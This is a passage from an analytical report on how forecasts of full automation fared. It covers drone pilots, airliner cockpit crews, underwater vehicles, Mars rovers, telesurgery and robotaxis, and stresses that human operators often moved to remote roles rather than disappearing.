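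*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can do the mission, from trust, the willingness to use it. It also examined whether experience produced trust. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat were not significantly more favourable to them than other controllers. Those who had worked with drones more than average favoured them slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.31). The evidence that contact with drone crews had an effect was stronger, though it also fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.11). On average, the controllers had met the crew face to face before 12% of strikes by crewed aircraft and 6% of those by drones.

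A group of drone pilots and other specialists replied in War on the Rocks that the findings did not match what they had seen in hundreds of engagements. They had an obvious stake in the answer, but they were right that the evidence had limits. Macdonald and Schneider collected their data in 2014 and early 2015 and found participants partly through other participants, so the sample was not random. Macdonald and Schneider accepted that later experience might explain the disagreement. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treated the survey as a guide to the limitations of current drones and predicted that troops would learn to trust them.

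Both kinds of aircraft in the survey had a human pilot, so the controllers were expressing a preference about where that pilot sat. A forecaster cannot infer from the results how they would feel about an aircraft that chose its own targets. The controllers also described what they would want, but in a real fight they may have to take whatever aircraft is overhead. Still, because confidence was not enough, a drone that matched a crewed aircraft in every test might not have replaced it for this job.

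There is a different reason to keep crews on aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that an enemy could hack such an aircraft if it were uncrewed, or that its operators could lose control of it. Even a small chance of either might outweigh any savings from removing the pilots.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

Airlines steadily removed people from the cockpit for several decades. Around 1950, a long-distance airliner could carry two pilots and three specialists on the flight deck.

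| Specialist | Work | What replaced it | When most of the jobs went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanged Morse messages with the ground | Voice radio that the pilots could use themselves | 1950s and early 1960s |
| Navigator | Fixed the aircraft's position over oceans, partly by the stars | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation, which tracks position from the aircraft's own motion | 1960s and early 1970s |
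| Flight engineer | Watched and adjusted engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure | Simpler jet engines, automatic controls and warning displays | 1980s, on new types |

The flight engineer's departure took longest to settle. Until the mid-1960s an American rule required one on airliners above 80,000 pounds, regardless of workload. Regulators then began to judge crew size by workload, and Douglas built the DC-9 and Boeing the 737 for two pilots. The pilots' union objected, and some American airlines flew the 737 with three people in the cockpit for years. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the coming generation of airliners. The Boeing 747 had entered service in 1970 with a flight engineer, but the 747-400, which followed in 1989, was flown by two pilots without one.

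Large airliners still have two pilots in 2026, contrary to what extrapolating from those dates would have suggested. The cockpit had lost three people in a little over thirty years, or about one every eleven years. At that rate, the next would have gone in the 1990s and the last in the 2000s. Pilots have stayed even though airliners have been able to land themselves at suitably equipped airports since the 1960s, and in 2020 Airbus completed tests in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically using cameras.

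Manufacturers have proposed two ways to reduce cockpit crews further. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could adequately show that even extended minimum-crew operations were as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

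Several of the problems they identified had little to do with flying skill. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and a colleague woken in an emergency would be groggy for some minutes. Nobody would be there to catch the pilot's mistakes or share a sudden rise in workload, and a pilot alone for hours would need to use the toilet. The finding was that this arrangement had not been shown to be safe enough, not that it was dangerous, so a better cockpit could still pass the test later. EASA has since turned to cockpit technology that would help two pilots.

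### Why the last two are harder to remove

When the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer each left the cockpit, the two pilots took over whatever the new equipment could not do. Automation therefore had to cover only most of each specialist's work. Removing the second pilot would leave one person to take over the work that automation could not do, and removing the last pilot would leave nobody on board to do it.

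The specialists also had jobs that an engineer could list, such as fixing a position or balancing the fuel. Pilots have such tasks too, but they are also responsible for anything nobody has listed. To remove pilots, a designer has to provide for events that nobody has specified and persuade a regulator that the design does so.

The two pilots also back each other up. Suppose each pilot had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming incapacitated on any flight (an invented figure). Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so with one pilot per aircraft, about 40 flights a year would have nobody able to fly the plane. With two pilots whose illnesses were unrelated, both would be incapacitated on one flight in a trillion, or about once in 25,000 years. Bad food or fumes can affect both at once, so the true benefit is smaller, but still very large.

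The aircraft would have to land those forty flights safely by itself or with help from the ground. So before an airline can go from two pilots to one, it needs an aircraft that can fly without any, at least in an emergency. Going from three people to two never required that. The airline must also pay much of the cost of removing both pilots when it removes the first, while saving only one salary per flight at that stage.

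A second pilot working from an office, as the Air Force's Predator crews did, could share the workload and notice if the pilot on board fell ill. But radio links fail and can be attacked, so the aircraft would still need to be able to fly without help from the ground. The Air Force could also tolerate losses that an airline could not. According to Mindell, it had lost more than seventy Predators to crashes. Lifts and trains were easier to automate because they can usually stop where they are when something goes wrong, while an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

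Small aircraft suggest how the obstacle might eventually be overcome. Many light aircraft and some business jets already fly with one pilot. In 2020 American regulators approved a system from the avionics company Garmin for emergencies in which that pilot can no longer fly. A passenger presses a button, and the system chooses an airport and lands the aircraft. An airliner would need an equivalent that worked with hundreds of people on board, at busy airports and after other equipment had failed. Regulators would want evidence about how it handled emergencies, but these are too rare to provide much.

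## When did people move to a control room instead of disappearing?

A satellite link let the Predator's pilots fly it from the ground instead of from a cockpit. Remote operation is an alternative to an onboard crew because it gives the machine a person's judgement without the cost and danger of carrying that person. It is also an alternative to full autonomy, because designers need to prepare the machine only for events that unfold faster than the remote operator can respond. Forecasters who compare only crewed and autonomous machines leave out remote operation, which is often the option chosen.

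How much a person can do remotely depends on the link's delay and its bandwidth, the amount of data it carries each second. The shortest possible delay is the round-trip distance divided by the signal's speed. Radio travels at about 300,000 km per second and light in an optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. Sound in seawater travels at only 1.5 km per second, but an untethered vehicle in deep water has to use it because seawater absorbs radio.

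| Machine | Signal | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Tethered vehicle two miles (3.2 km) down | Light in a fibre | 0.00003 seconds |
| Untethered vehicle at the same depth | Sound | 4.3 seconds |
| Spacecraft 400 km overhead | Radio, direct | 0.003 seconds |
| The same spacecraft | Radio, through a relay satellite in a 24-hour orbit | About 0.5 seconds |
| Rover on the Moon | Radio | 2.6 seconds |
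| Rover on Mars | Radio | 6 to 44 minutes, depending on the planets' positions |

An engineer on a ship waits longer for a response from an untethered robot on the sea floor than a controller on Earth waits for one from the Moon. Bandwidth is just as restrictive. If an acoustic modem sends 5,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte photograph takes nearly 27 minutes to reach the ship, so nobody can steer by live video. A tether removes both problems but limits where the vehicle can go.

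The link also has to save enough travel to be worth having. A submersible that sinks at 30 metres a minute takes about an hour and three-quarters to descend two miles and as long to return, which leaves the people inside less than four and a half hours to work on an eight-hour dive. A tethered vehicle can stay down for days while its pilots change shifts on the ship.

### Seabed capsules and tethered robots

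In the early 1970s, oil companies planning for deep water expected to send people down. *ROVing the Depths*, in Invention & Technology, reports that most designs of 1973 assumed oilfield equipment would always need hands-on work by people. Diving bells and submersibles would carry workers to steel capsules on the seabed, where they could reach the wellheads and pumps in shirtsleeves, with masks to protect them from asphyxiating gases. The companies experimented with crewed submersibles and seabed enclosures through the rest of the decade.

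Remotely operated vehicles (ROVs), which a pilot controls through a tether, did not look like serious rivals to divers. Shell's early Mobot weighed 7,000 pounds, and one engineer called it "basically a swimming socket wrench". According to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society, it got tangled so often that Shell had to keep paying divers to rescue it, and people called it "a diver's best friend". The US Navy had more success. *A Brief History*, an account of the ROV industry, credits the technology with recovering a nuclear bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and with saving the crew of a sunken submersible off Ireland in 1973, when they had only minutes of air left.

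Commercial operators took more than fifteen years to adopt remotely operated vehicles (ROVs) widely, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Oceans* (1999). At a trade conference in 1982, a Norwegian executive said that ROVs performed excellently in the conditions they were built for but were "unable to adapt" outside them. OE Digital's *UTC* lists crewed submersibles and dry chambers among the alternatives companies were still considering that year.

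By the late 1980s the industry had accepted ROVs, and Maslin notes in *Sea change* that companies were developing seabed equipment specifically for them. The vehicles had improved, but engineers had also changed the job to suit a clumsy mechanical hand. The forecasters of 1973 had assumed that only a person could operate the equipment, much as Clarke had assumed that only a resident engineer could keep the electronics running. *ROVs play increasing role in offshore development* (Bitto, 2015) reported that ROVs routinely worked 10,000 feet down, far beyond the reach of divers, and had also replaced divers in some shallower water. The seabed capsules never became the normal way to run an oilfield, but the work still needed pilots on the surface.

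### Autonomous vehicles that report back

Many engineers expected the next underwater vehicles to have no tether and no pilot. But according to Mindell's account in MIT News' *Robots and us*, sending a fully automated vehicle out alone became less attractive as underwater communications improved, because submersibles "are more effective when they have even a little communication" with the people monitoring them.

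An operator who sends decisions instead of steering needs little communication with the vehicle. The US Navy's AUSS, an untethered search vehicle, normally ran by itself and reported its status by sound. Its operators could tell it at any time to go somewhere new, hover, search an area or come home, according to a description on the Federation of American Scientists website. A command such as "search here" takes a few bytes, and a four-second delay hardly affects it.

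Lindzey (2020) gives the example of Sentry, an autonomous vehicle that maps the sea floor for scientists. Sentry could surface by itself when it finished a survey, but its team usually has it circle near the bottom until an operator on the ship triggers the ascent, because the ship may not be in position to collect it. At the surface, the acoustic link stops working, and waves or a passing ship could damage a vehicle that would cost millions to replace.

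Mindell's finding rests on engineering experience, including his own, not on a measured comparison of vehicles with and without a link. A geochemist who often used Sentry's pilotless predecessor, ABE, told the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts that it sampled better than a person could because it did not get bored, and that it matched some ROV surveys in a fraction of the time. The evidence supports leaving a routine survey to the machine while people choose where it goes and when it stops.

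Crewed submersibles still have a smaller role, carrying scientists who want to see a site directly and collect samples. WHOI's Alvin still makes such dives, but WHOI says its dive plans now rarely go ahead without information from an autonomous scout. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, the main drawbacks of a crew are that its endurance limits the working day and that it needs life support. An ROV can also show live video to many scientists at once, while a submersible has only a few seats. Forecasts that people would go to the deep sea held for a few research dives but not for most industrial work.

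### Mars rovers

The signal delay between Earth and Mars makes it impractical to steer a rover in real time. If a driver on Earth moved a rover one metre at a time and waited to see the result of each move, a 100-metre drive would take between ten hours and three days. Controllers have even fewer chances to intervene than this suggests, because a rover sends most of its data through orbiters that pass overhead a few times a day. Controllers usually send one set of instructions for each Martian day.

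The rover therefore has to handle whatever happens between messages. It photographs the ground ahead, identifies rocks and slopes it cannot cross, and plans a path around them. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, covered most of its distance this way in its first years. Software on an older rover, Curiosity, can choose a rock for the rover's laser to analyse when no scientist is available.

Scientists still decide which region the rover explores, which rocks deserve days of study and what the laser software should look for. In an extract from his book quoted by MIT News, Mindell calls the rovers "programmable, mobile laboratories" rather than scientists. Longer communication delays moved people from steering to setting goals but did not remove them. As the rover drove more autonomously, the scientists had more places to investigate.

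Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, misjudged where those people would be. In 1980 he complained that controllers had needed a week of planning to make the Viking 2 lander turn over a stone. He thought the best way to explore a planet was to put people in orbit around it and have them operate robots on the surface. That would have cut the signal delay to a fraction of a second, but it would have required sending a crew to Mars. NASA instead kept the people on Earth and gave the rovers more autonomy.

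### Minsky's remote-controlled economy

Minsky's complaint about Viking came in *Telepresence* (1980), an essay that proposed mechanical hands so good that the operator, wearing a jacket lined with sensors and motors, would hardly notice the difference from real ones. Minsky thought developing them might take 10 to 20 years and $1 billion. If planning started at once, there could be "a remote-controlled economy by the twenty-first century". Miners would stay above ground, technicians would repair reactors without being exposed to radiation, and a labourer in Botswana or India could sell manual skills in Japan. Later, many operators would hand their tasks to robots and become supervisors.

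Nobody set up the central programme he asked for, so the forecast was never tested in the way he specified. Parts of it came true anyway, particularly under the sea, but most people who work with their hands still go to where the work is.

Minsky blamed the slow progress on engineers being too good at solving immediate problems. When a mechanical hand could not join two pipes, they redesigned the pipe fittings instead of improving the hand. He saw this as stagnation, but ROVs took over offshore oilfield work in much the same way. He also said little about the cheapest alternative for most jobs, a person who already lives nearby. A remote plumber needs an expensive robot at the customer's house, so it is cheaper to send a local plumber in a van.

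### Surgical robots built for distance

Surgical robots are a closer test of this, because the robotic hands did arrive roughly when Minsky predicted. *Origins of Robotic Surgery* (George, Brand and colleagues, 2018) traces the main line of development to SRI, a research institute in California, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA wanted to treat soldiers in the first minutes after they were wounded. A surgeon in a field hospital would operate on the casualty through a robot in an armoured vehicle, with a medic beside it.

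In 1993, a surgeon in a tent used SRI's cable-linked system to stitch pig intestine inside a mannequin 30 metres away. By 1996, SRI had replaced the cable with a microwave link that worked over 5 km. But the vehicle used in these tests stood still throughout, and SRI never intended its prototype for use on people. In 2007, another military project demonstrated its system successfully but lost its funding before the final animal trials.

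SRI licensed the technology to Intuitive Surgical, whose da Vinci robot received American approval for general surgery in 2000. The first da Vinci could not operate over a distance, because a cable connected it directly to the surgeon's console. Intuitive had chosen to promote its jointed instruments instead of telemedicine, according to *Diffusion and adoption of the surgical robot in urology*. A surgeon sitting a few metres from the patient still benefited, because the robot filtered out tremor, scaled down the surgeon's movements and bent its instruments inside a small space. The American College of Surgeons (2023) reported Intuitive's count of more than 12 million procedures with its robots by 2023.

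Long-distance operations remained rare. In September 2001, Jacques Marescaux in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg using ZEUS, a rival robot. The average delay was 155 milliseconds and the telecommunications cost more than $1 million. Intuitive merged with ZEUS's maker in 2003 and soon phased the robot out. At about the same time, a Canadian team under Mehran Anvari began operating on patients in distant community hospitals, with delays of 150 to 200 milliseconds.

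Anvari thought a delay of about 200 milliseconds was the most a surgeon could manage. Light in a fibre can travel 40,000 km in that time, enough to reach any point on Earth and return, but real networks are slower. In 2008, surgeons in Denver completed kidney removals on pigs in California despite a delay of 450 milliseconds, so Anvari's limit is not strict. The delay from Cincinnati, however, was 900 milliseconds, and some of the picture was lost on the way. Bad connections therefore held telesurgery back, though the Canadian service shows that they cannot have been the only obstacle.

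The operating room also still needed people. In SRI's animal experiments, an assistant had to change the robot's instruments, and a human patient needs an anaesthetist and somebody who can take over if the link fails. If that person is a surgeon, the remote surgeon adds specialist skill but doesn't reduce the number of surgeons the hospital needs on site. The added skill is valuable in a remote town but not in a city hospital with specialists on its staff. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer*, a 2026 review, adds regulation, ethics, logistics and cost to the reasons for slow adoption.

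### Telesurgery in 2025 and 2026

Telesurgery has since begun to spread, and the evidence that it works has improved. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran the first randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*. They assigned 72 patients having prostate or kidney operations at five Chinese hospitals to a surgeon either in the hospital or 1,000 to 2,800 km away. The average delay on each route was between 20 and 48 milliseconds. All 32 of the remote operations that went ahead succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The other local operation was postponed before it began because a cable had been crushed.

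The trial aimed to show that the success rate of remote surgery was no more than ten percentage points below that of local surgery. The estimated rate was two points higher, with a 95% interval from three points lower to fifteen points higher. That met the target, but 32 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%. The medical teams also judged success themselves, knowing which kind of operation they had done. Each remote operation had a spare console and a local surgeon in the patient's room, so the trial tested whether the lead surgeon could work from elsewhere, but not whether the hospital could do without a surgeon on site.

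Commercial use is growing from a small base. In February 2026, the Chinese manufacturer MicroPort said that surgeons had used its Toumai robot for nearly 800 remote operations in more than 20 countries, and that all the operations had succeeded (MicroPort's *Toumai® Laparoscopic Surgical Robot Surpasses 200 Global Commercial Orders* (2026)). That is about one remote operation for every 15,000 operations Intuitive had counted by 2023. By June, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Lula tries Shanghai-made robot in simulated remote surgery* (2026), 13 countries had approved the remote system and it had obtained European certification.

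Some of these operations are done more to demonstrate the technology than to save travel. In June 2026, three Thai urologists sat at a console in Shanghai and removed the prostate of a patient 3,000 km away in Thailand, according to MicroPort's *Toumai® Surgical Robotic System Completes Cross-Border Telesurgery Between China and Thailand* (2026).

American regulators have been slower. As of October 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any device for long-distance surgery, although it had authorised an experimental operation that June by Vipul Patel in Florida on a man in Angola (Healthcare Brew, 2025). On 25 October 2026, Patel performed the first such operation between two American hospitals, 35 miles apart. A qualified surgeon stayed beside the patient throughout, according to ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics*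 (2026). By then, the FDA was planning a two-day public workshop on how to evaluate robots with remote or autonomous capabilities (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026).

Even if telesurgery is safe, it may not help health systems. *Remote Telesurgery Versus Local Minimally Invasive Surgery*, a review that searched the literature up to August 2025, found only one study comparing the two in living patients and concluded that the wider benefits were unproven. Nearly all robotic surgeons still work in the same room as the patient, though the early forecasts may yet come true decades late.

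### Remote workers behind automatic services

Some companies have moved people to a distant office while presenting the service as automatic. Amazon's Just Walk Out system used cameras and shelf sensors to track what shoppers took, so they could leave a store without stopping at a till. In April 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the system relied on more than 1,000 people in India to watch and label video. It said about 700 of every 1,000 purchases in 2022 had needed human review, against an internal target of 50 per 1,000.

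Amazon disputed this, saying that the reviewers mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits, when the software could not determine what a shopper had bought. The accounts may partly describe different years or count different tasks, and outsiders cannot tell which is more accurate without Amazon's records. In both accounts, people reviewed recordings afterwards, a role that a forecaster counting cashiers in the shop would have missed.

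1X's home robot NEO is closer to what Minsky had in mind. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter found that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything the robot did in her demonstration. 1X said NEO would do simple chores by itself, and owners could book an employee to control it for unfamiliar ones, which would also produce training data. Owners would approve each session and could put parts of the house off limits. The reporting largely matches the company's account, because 1X told customers about the operators before selling them the robot.

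At sea or on Mars, remote links save a dangerous or expensive journey. Shops and houses are easy to reach, and companies use the links there to sell a service before their software can do the whole job, and sometimes to hire people where wages are lower. These remote workers are easier to remove than a Mars rover's scientists, because the company has a reason to replace them as soon as the software improves.

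## What became of the forecast that cars would need no driver?

In the mid-2010s, executives of technology and car companies promised that cars would soon drive themselves, often giving a date. The table shows how five of these promises had turned out by their deadlines, with separate scores for the machine and for human involvement.

| Who and when | Forecast | The machine at the deadline | The people at the deadline |
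|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People could "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this" | Largely right: members of the public near Phoenix were riding in Google's cars in 2017 | Brin's sentence made no forecast; an employee sat at the wheel |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | Urmson's son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | Wrong: the cars worked only in a small area | Wrong: teenagers still had to learn to drive |
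| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Wrong | Wrong, if "complete" meant no supervision: Tesla's drivers still had to watch the road |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A mass-produced car for ride-hailing in 2021, in which "a driver is not going to be required" | Wrong: Ford's partner Argo AI was still testing | Wrong: Argo's cars carried safety drivers |
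| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | Wrong | Wrong: people drove nearly all Lyft's passengers |

Brin came closest, partly because he promised so little. None of these statements mentioned staff who might help the cars from elsewhere.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), reproduces a chart of twenty predictions by senior executives, eighteen of which had fallen due by the end of 2025. By his count, none of those eighteen had come true, even late. Because the chart collects prominent claims rather than a random sample, it cannot show how often the industry's forecasts failed in general. Brooks also scores strictly, since he does not count a car with remote helpers as self-driving.

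Most of these forecasts failed first because the cars weren't capable enough. Their predictions about people can be tested only now that the cars work in a growing number of cities.

### The fleets of 2026

Google's car project became Waymo in 2016. It had about 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also mentions a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

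Counts of Waymo's cities differ slightly. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 in September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 metropolitan areas by late October. Bloomberg's estimates, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Those three cities had roughly two-thirds of the fleet, while Denver and San Antonio had only dozens of cars each.

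Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The ride count comes from the state regulator's data, as reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The data also show that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

### Mindell's forecast

Mindell made the opposite prediction in October 2015. According to MIT News, he thought Google's fully driverless approach would not be the most successful one. He argued that the cars would have to identify every nearby object correctly, rely on perfectly updated maps and avoid all software faults, and that people would be uncomfortable handing control of their driving to "a big, opaque corporation". He based the forecast on "40 years' worth of examples" from spacecraft, submersibles and aircraft, whose developers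 had often promised full automation and then kept a person somewhere in the system.

In an interview with IEEE Spectrum that month, Mindell expected fully autonomous vehicles only in niches such as college campuses, military bases and Disney World, where conditions are controlled and change little. In other settings, he wanted engineers to aim for a "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale, where a person could turn on the automation when it helped.

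Mindell was wrong that driverless cars would be confined to niches such as campuses. Waymo limits its cars to set areas, but these include downtown San Francisco, and hundreds of thousands of riders a week are evidently comfortable enough with the company to use them. The cars operate well above level five, at which a machine waits for a person's approval before acting. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that there was no evidence that taking human judgement out of the loop would make driving safer. Waymo has since reported that, over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas.

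But he was right that people would remain somewhere in the system, as Waymo's remote staff do. His central claim about which model would be most successful has also held so far, if success means the number of cars on the road. The Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington think tank, points out that driverless cars exist as fleets in restricted areas, and that nobody can buy one that drives itself everywhere (Eno). The United States has about 260 million cars, and about one in 65,000 of them is Waymo's. But Mindell set no date, and a few years of rapid growth could still prove him wrong. He also told IEEE Spectrum that he was "hoping" for the future he argued for, so his forecast, like Mabus's about the F-35, partly expressed what he wanted.

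His examples may have misled him about where the people would be. Unlike an airliner, a robotaxi whose software can't determine what to do can usually slow down or pull over for a few seconds while someone in an office looks at its camera images.

### Nobody in the car, or nobody involved?

The accuracy of Brooks's own forecasts depends heavily on what "driverless" means. On 1 January 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he did not concede that his forecast was wrong, because humans were in the loop. That year he added a scoring category called "hemming and hawing" for machines that appear to work without people but have undisclosed human help.

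This is generous to Brooks, because his 2018 prediction did not mention remote staff and he created the category only after the service had appeared. He replies that in 2018 everyone understood a self-driving car to be one that needed no human input beyond a destination, and he holds the companies to the same standard. If "driverless" means that nobody drives from inside the car, Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic, and Waymo fulfilled its early promises late. If it means that nobody is involved at all, he has not yet been wrong, and no company has delivered what it promised. Anyone writing a forecasting question about driverless cars has to choose between these meanings, because the question could resolve decades later under one than under the other.

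Brooks also argues that a car that relies on remote help falls short of SAE's level 4, at which a car drives itself within set limits and never needs a person to take over. Waymo cites the same standard in its defence, because the standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. On Waymo's reading, a level 4 car may receive remote advice as long as it does all the driving.

His predictions about the speed of expansion are easier to score. He said in 2018 that robotaxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. That still looks likely to be right, since Waymo operates in about 15 areas. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to reach ten cities during the year, which was too low.

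### What remote assistants can and cannot do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can offer information or advice but cannot steer or brake the lorries. If nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway.

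Waymo works similarly. According to its letter to Markey, a car in an ambiguous situation sends a request, which the system passes to an available agent trained for that kind of question. The agent may simply check whether the car is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits, and usually resolves the question itself before the agent answers. If advice does arrive, the car can use or reject it, and the agent is then free to take a request from any other car.

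These agents do not watch particular cars, and they cannot prevent a collision. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the American centres, and about 250 to those abroad, but agents also need time to look and respond, so their advice takes seconds. A separate American team handles crashes, police and towing. It has one tool close to remote driving, which can prompt a car stopped on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo said nobody had ever used this tool outside training.

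About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents were in the Philippines.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman rejects the distinction between advice and driving. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. By this report's definitions, Waymo's staff give remote assistance and do not teleoperate, but Koopman is right that advice can cause harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the case as a reason to doubt companies' assurances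 that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen over time but treated the rate as a trade secret. Brooks writes, without giving a source, that people believe the rate to be one request every few miles. Seventy agents on duty around the clock would have about 706,000 minutes a week to handle requests, while the fleet drives four million miles. If the cars made a request every three miles, agents would have 32 seconds for each, assuming they never paused. Many interactions last only seconds, and the cars withdraw many requests, so Brooks's figure is possible, but the published figures are also consistent with a much lower rate.

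Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week. By the same figures, the agents had an average of at most 1.8 minutes for each ride, including time spent waiting for work, whereas a taxi driver is present for the whole journey.

### Tesla's front-seat monitors

In its letter to Markey, Tesla described its service in Austin, Texas, as "fully autonomous" since June 2025. But Brooks reports that for most of that year an employee sat in the front passenger seat of each car to intervene if something looked unsafe, and sometimes had to move to the driver's seat. By the definitions used here, the cars were crewed, even though the driver's seat was usually empty. Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (August 2026) that the fleet appeared to be operating without such supervision. Brooks's January claim that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real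 service now looks premature.

Tesla also gives its remote staff more power than Waymo does. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it directly. They can take control only when the car is almost stationary, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car at once instead of waiting for someone to reach it.

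In 2025, Waymo and Tesla both carried passengers in robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla had an employee in the front passenger seat who could affect the trip, while the nearest Waymo employee able to do so might have been in Arizona or the Philippines.

### Who does the rest of the taxi driver's work?

Driving is only part of a taxi driver's job. *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) traced each task through taxi companies, app-based services such as Uber, and early robotaxi services. It drew on eleven robotaxi rides, interviews with thirteen experts and two earlier studies of drivers.

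| Task | With a driver | In a robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
| Answering passengers' questions | Driver, sometimes with an app | Remote assistant and app |
| Cleaning and refuelling | Driver | Service technician |
| Dealing with a crash or flat tyre | Driver | Field support agent |
| Watching over the trip and advising the car | Nobody | Remote assistant |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic, now also for sensors |

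Robotaxi companies had their own vehicles and staff, so they looked more like traditional taxi firms than like Uber. Kaplan and colleagues doubted that remote assistance would ever disappear entirely, because unusual situations will always arise on the road, but they expected each assistant to look after more cars.

Some of this work is easy to overlook because a human driver would have done it without anyone counting it as work. Brooks describes an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays people about $20 for minor jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

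Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) extended the research in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, using occupation data, observation and further interviews. They found that automating the driving led companies to regroup tasks across the whole service, including tasks the software did not touch. They call the three patterns of change distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. For example, companies distributed the driver's remaining tasks among remote assistants, technicians and field agents.

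*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) estimates that moving work from taxis to robotaxis would eliminate 57% to 76% of frontline jobs, though the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. It adds up each service's costs item by item, using observations of working robotaxis, documents and 27 expert interviews. Part of the comparison used data from existing taxi companies, according to GW Engineering's *Rethinking the Road* (2024).

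The estimate covers only frontline staff, not the engineers who write the software. It assumes that robotaxis replace taxis and does not predict when or whether they will. Its staffing figures reflect services of the early 2020s, and a company would employ fewer assistants if each could handle more cars. Cheaper rides might increase demand, and therefore employment. If the number of workers per ride stayed the same as in the model, robotaxis would have to provide between 2.3 and 4.2 times as many rides as the taxis they replaced to employ as many people.

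This is compatible with the argument of Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that people will still have to change tyres and calibrate sensors (Fortune, 2026). But the model suggests there will be far fewer of these jobs than of the driving jobs they replace.

Kaplan and colleagues found that robotaxis cost less to run than taxis, even with these staff. The comparison depended most on how much of the time the cars were in use and how far they drove in a year, so removing more workers would not solve the problem of Waymo's empty miles in California.

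### How many cars can one person look after?

The fan-out of a remote assistant depends on two quantities. Neglect time, N, is how long a car runs between the end of one request and the start of the next. Interaction time, I, is how long the assistant spends on each request. Each car repeats a cycle of length N + I and needs the assistant for I of it. An assistant with n cars therefore has n × I minutes of work to do in every N + I minutes, and can keep up only if

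n × I ≤ N + I, or n ≤ N/I + 1.

If a car runs for 60 minutes between requests and each request takes 2 minutes, the ceiling is 60/2 + 1 = 31 cars. Engineers could raise it to 61 by either doubling the neglect time to 120 minutes or halving the interaction time to one minute.

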